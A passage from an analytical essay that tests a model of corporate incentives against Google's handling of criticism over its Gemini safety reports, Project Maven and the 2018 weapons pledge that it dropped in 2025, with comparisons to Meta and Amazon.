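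The evidence about governments is more mixed. Google signed Europe's code of practice, used some of the code's language in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, and made a formal agreement with UK AISI. But it never publicly answered the demands in PauseAI's letter one by one, and the many legislators who signed the letter got no public reply either. Google seems to have treated officials who could fine it or test its models differently from politicians who could do neither.

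Two facts count against both this prediction and the legal explanation. Google publicly named its testers although no law required it to, and it published its documents less promptly after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

The prediction about important models seems to fit the contrast between the Gemini 3 Pro report and the brief cards for minor versions. But it fails for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose release started the dispute. That was Google's most capable model, and it came out without any safety documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but got only nine pages. Google published full reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, each the first model of a new generation. A rule that Google reports fully on new generations would fit better, but it is based on only two cases and was devised to fit them.

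Google has avoided a binding timetable, as the model predicts, but this was easy to predict because companies normally avoid such promises. The model also helps explain why the promise is unattractive. A company that usually publishes on launch day already gets most of the benefit. A written rule would add something only when the report wasn't ready, and that is also when waiting might put the company at a disadvantage to a rival that was launching.

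### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google has not always answered critics with a denial. In March 2018 the press revealed that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

Google at first defended the work as non-offensive. Then, on 1 June, the head of its cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Six days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

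Google's response in 2018 was faster and firmer than anything it did about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company gave up a contract and published a rule, which is the most demanding grade of response, so the prediction that Google will improve without conceding anything is wrong for 2018.

The model can explain the difference, because the critics were Google's own staff. Machine learning engineers were scarce, and rivals were eager to hire them. Losing a few hundred would have cost Google far more than giving up the contract. Managers told employees the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they hoped for much larger deals later. King (2011) gives another reason disruption may work well against companies: a few senior managers make the decisions, and the public has few ordinary ways to reach them. Employees, unlike the public, can reach these managers at staff meetings.

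The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google removed the list of banned uses from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer rules out weapons.

By then the incentives had changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work in the previous year or so, and keeping a pledge that had cost Google little in 2018 could now mean losing large contracts. Google had also laid off thousands of people since 2023, which made a threat to resign less frightening.

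Because Google's pledge not to work on weapons was in writing, the company had to drop it publicly, and critics noticed at once. Without a written pledge, Google could have taken up weapons work without announcing a change. But publicity was the only consequence of dropping it. If Google had written a publication deadline into its safety framework in 2025, it could have removed the deadline just as easily once a launch became urgent enough.

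Seven weeks after removing the pledge, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nothing shows that the same people made both decisions, but both fit a company that had become more worried about falling behind than about criticism. The improvement in its reports after August 2025 is harder to explain this way, though Google may have found that publishing a report on launch day took little effort.

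### Why the fit proves little

All four predictions were made after the fact, when assumptions can easily be chosen to fit the known behaviour. The same model could have explained Google accepting every demand in the letter, by the conglomerate's larger loss in money, or ignoring everyone, by its smaller percentage loss.

The predicted difference between conglomerates and specialists also doesn't appear in the timing of reports. OpenAI had no advertising business to protect in 2025, yet its record on late reports that year was much like Google's. If a company with a tenth of the relative exposure were a tenth as responsive, Google would have lagged far behind OpenAI.

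Predictions about future releases would be a fairer test. If the reasoning is right, the next version of Google's framework will contain no publication deadline beyond what the law requires. Reports will be late most often when Google launches a model within days of a rival's launch. Large public customers will learn the names and dates of outside tests before the public does, though outsiders could check this only if a customer disclosed it. A Google rule that delayed a flagship model until its report was ready would be strong evidence against the reasoning.

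Meta provides a second test of the formula. It also makes most of its money from advertising, and in 2025 it gave away its Llama models and had no cloud business like Google's, so it gained little directly from customers' trust in its AI. The formula therefore predicts that Meta would respond less than Google, and it did. Meta published a thin model card for Llama 4, later improved only somewhat, and refused to sign the European code.

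That refusal contradicts the idea that diversified companies are generally careful with regulators, since Meta also faces many regulators. Google may differ because it sells to businesses and governments, or because of DeepMind's researchers, rather than because Alphabet is diversified. Google and Meta differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which of these matters.

Amazon would be a better comparison. It has retail, advertising and large cloud businesses, builds its own Nova models, and signed the Seoul commitments. Campaigners have paid much less attention to its safety reports than to Google's. Someone could record when Amazon released each Nova model, when it published the test results and whether it named the testers. If Amazon began publishing prompt, detailed reports in the same months as Google, without a campaign against it, laws and business customers would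 explain more of Google's improvement. If Amazon's reports stayed late or lacked detail, the critics would have a stronger claim to some of the credit.
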